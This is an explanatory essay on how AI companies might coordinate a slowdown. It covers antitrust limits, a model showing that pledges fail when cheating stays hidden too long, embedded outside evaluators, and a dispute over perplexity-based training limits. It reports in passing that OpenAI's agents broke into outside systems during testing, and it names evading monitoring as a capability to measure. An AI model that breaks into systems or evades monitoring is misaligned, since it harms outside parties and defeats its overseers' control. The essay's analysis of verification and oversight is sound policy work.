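Alaga and Schuett described four ways for developers to coordinate a pause: responding to public pressure, signing an agreement with each other, all hiring the same auditor, and following a law. They recognized that antitrust law might restrict cooperation between competitors.

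The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to produce less is a classic violation. Concern for safety is a weak defense on its own. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court answered that the Act does not allow a defense based on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable.

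Even a public offer can create antitrust risk. On a 2004 call with investors, the chief executive of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, said the company would end a price war if its one main rival stopped pursuing its customers, and resume the war if the rival did not. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. The pledge "We will slow down if you do" has the same form. A lawyer could reasonably advise an AI executive to say it less precisely, although rivals would learn more from a precise statement.

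AI companies would have better arguments than Valassis if their agreement concerned safety tests rather than prices or release dates. Courts often judge joint technical standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement not to train past a certain point without adequate monitoring is easier to defend on that basis than an agreement to release one model a year each.

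Companies can also reduce the legal risk by involving the government. They can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act gives some protection to voluntary agreements that the government sponsors, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. Both options depend on an administration whose president has said he will not put on the brakes. Congress could also impose a limit by law, which would provide the enforcement that an assurance contract needs and spare companies from having to make an agreement with each other. Amodei's November outline for an AI law includes embedded evaluators and speed limits.

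Antitrust law does not prevent a company from slowing down on its own and hoping that others will follow, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run. Acting alone is legally safer, but the company gives up the protection of an assurance contract and has to rely on being able to speed up again.

### How hidden progress undermines a pledge

Companies that cannot sue each other can still punish a broken pledge by racing again. This threat deters cheating only if rivals notice the cheating in time. Fudenberg and Koh show how quickly they must notice it, using a version of their model in which a company's newest capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag *L* before deployment.

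In the equilibrium that sustains pacing, each company paces until it sees evidence that its rival has gone faster, and then races forever. A company that cheats can race for *L* units of time before its rival reacts. By then it is ahead by (1 − *g*)*L*, where *g* is the speed of safety work. The rival then races too, but it cannot close the gap because both companies are now moving at the maximum speed.

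With the values used earlier (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2) and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety level, pacing is worth $1/2.5 = 0.4$. To find the value of cheating, start with the cheater's profits. While the rival is still pacing, they grow at a rate of 1.5. Subtracting this from the discount rate of 3 and the hazard of 0.9 leaves 2.4, the rate at which later profits lose value to the cheater. Once the rival races too, profits grow at a rate of only 1, and the corresponding figure is 2.9. The value of cheating is therefore

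$$B(L) = \frac{1 - e^{-2.4L}}{2.4} + \frac{e^{-2.4L}}{2.9} \approx 0.4167 - 0.0718\,e^{-2.4L}$$

| Lag before a rival can react | Value of cheating | Value of pacing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Pace |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.400 | Pace |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.400 | Pace |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 | About equal |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 | Cheat |
| 2 | 0.416 | 0.400 | Cheat |

The two values are equal at a lag of about 0.61, which Fudenberg and Koh call *L**. If the lag is longer, no pledge to pace can last, even between companies that both prefer pacing together to racing together. The units of time are the model's own, so 0.61 does not correspond to any number of months.

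The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard. With the other values unchanged, the same formulas give a longest lag of 0.09 if the hazard is 0.6 and 0.35 if it is 0.8. At 1.0 or above, pacing can survive any lag, because even undetected cheating is too dangerous to be worthwhile. Below 0.5, it cannot survive at all. Between 0.5 and 1.0, the lower companies think the hazard is, the faster they need to detect cheating.

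Transparency makes pacing possible but does not ensure it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Even companies with excellent monitoring need a reason to expect each other to pace, and a public pledge could provide one.

The model assumes that hidden systems create neither profit nor danger until the company deploys them, which may make cheating look too attractive. But OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems while they were still being tested, so a company that raced in secret could face the danger well before it earned any extra profit. Its rival would face the danger too, without being able to see it.

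The model also shows why a company might want outsiders to watch it. If a rival can see a breach immediately, the company no longer benefits from cheating, and the rival can work this out. Evaluators inside Anthropic can reduce Anthropic's temptation to cheat, but not Google's or xAI's. Each company has to open itself to inspection before they can all rely on each other.

### Evaluators inside the companies

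In September, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in every leading AI company. They would check that the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic began embedded evaluation with the consulting company Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

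On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, another evaluation organization, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices.

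*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove sensitive details. METR kept the right to disclose when Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material, so readers of its November assessment at least learned how much evidence was missing.

Before the METR team started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement could not work. METR shares a research center with some AI company staff and acknowledges that its employees have strong social ties to people at the companies. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges also argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

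Some of these objections matter less for a pledge between companies than for protecting the public. A bank supervisor needs the power to stop a bank from doing something dangerous. An evaluator who checks a pledge needs only to find out whether the company has kept it and to tell the other companies quickly, because they can punish a breach themselves. If Anthropic expelled its evaluators, rivals would notice and could treat the expulsion as a breach. Independence matters in both cases, since rivals will not trust a report from evaluators they think are protecting their friends.

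An outside evaluator could reduce the conflict between transparency and secrecy. It would see the research details that Anthropic keeps secret, but give rivals only a prompt yes or no on whether Anthropic has kept a pledge. The companies would have to agree in advance that the evaluator could publish a "no" without their permission.

The wording of a pledge also determines whether an evaluator can check it. If Anthropic had promised to go 20% slower, METR could not have told whether the company kept its promise, because METR was too unsure how much Anthropic had sped up. METR could much more easily have checked a promise not to start a training run above a certain size before January.

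Anthropic has also published some figures itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expected its own figures to change if companies coordinated on pacing. A shift of computing power away from training larger models would be useful evidence of a slowdown if an outsider confirmed it.

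OpenAI made the same promise about access in September but seems to have moved more slowly. The evaluation group Apollo Research had also announced a pilot "towards embedded evaluations" with OpenAI by early December, when Apollo published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

### A dispute over how to measure progress

Companies that want to pledge not to pass a limit need a way to measure how close they are to it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), Pachocki proposed basing such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training.

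A pre-trained model predicts the next fragment of a text, called a token, by giving each possible token a probability. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that power. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. That is a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1.

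Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models and acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

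Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements." Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone for this is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Pachocki left the exact limit and milestone to an industry standard.

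The Rupture Brief noted that Altman and Brockman's essay of November 30 did not name an outside body to verify such limits.

Rival companies cannot yet compare their scores. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code, and Anthropic uses different code. They also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses per token are 0.83 and 0.67. The second company's model would seem to have fallen below a limit of 0.70 although it is no better than the first.

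To solve this problem, a third party could easily create a shared test for all the companies, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). The third party could also measure loss per character instead of per token.

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the harder problem that loss does not register improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) still called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own loss curve. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reported the figures Kaplan used to illustrate this limitation for OpenAI's models.

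| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table and scores below both o1 and o3. A company could therefore keep a pledge about perplexity while its models became much more capable.

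Kaplan also warned that a limit on pre-training would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned in its post that companies could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. The study covered 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable reasoning models overall. If the same pattern held for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, which would still be a large slowdown. Ivanov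 was unsure that it would hold, especially if a limit made companies put more effort into the later stages of training.

A company could also cheat on the test. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss subtler ones, or be unsure whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

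Larsen and colleagues also worried that companies would keep discovering better training methods while a limit held, and that a company that broke its pledge could then use them all at once. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, it could gain a large lead before its rivals had time to react, so the longer a limit lasted, the more tempting it would be to break. They would prefer to limit research on training methods too, but they still supported the simple version of Pachocki's proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judged whether companies complied.

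*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores, even if nobody could compare them at first. Anthropic did so four days later, and Kaplan described this as responding in kind. OpenAI had taken a small risk by revealing something useful to its competitors. Companies could build confidence through more exchanges like this before they attempted a pledge that required a larger sacrifice.

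Kaplan wanted to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI was speeding up AI research. The Rupture Brief reported that he also suggested having embedded evaluators check companies' figures. Several measures would gauge the danger better than perplexity alone and would be harder to cheat on, but they would make it harder for everyone to agree that someone had broken a pledge. If a company stayed within two limits but slightly exceeded a third that depended on an evaluator's judgment, one rival might see a breach and start racing while another saw none. The companies would therefore need to agree in advance exactly which result would release them all from the pledge and who would announce it.
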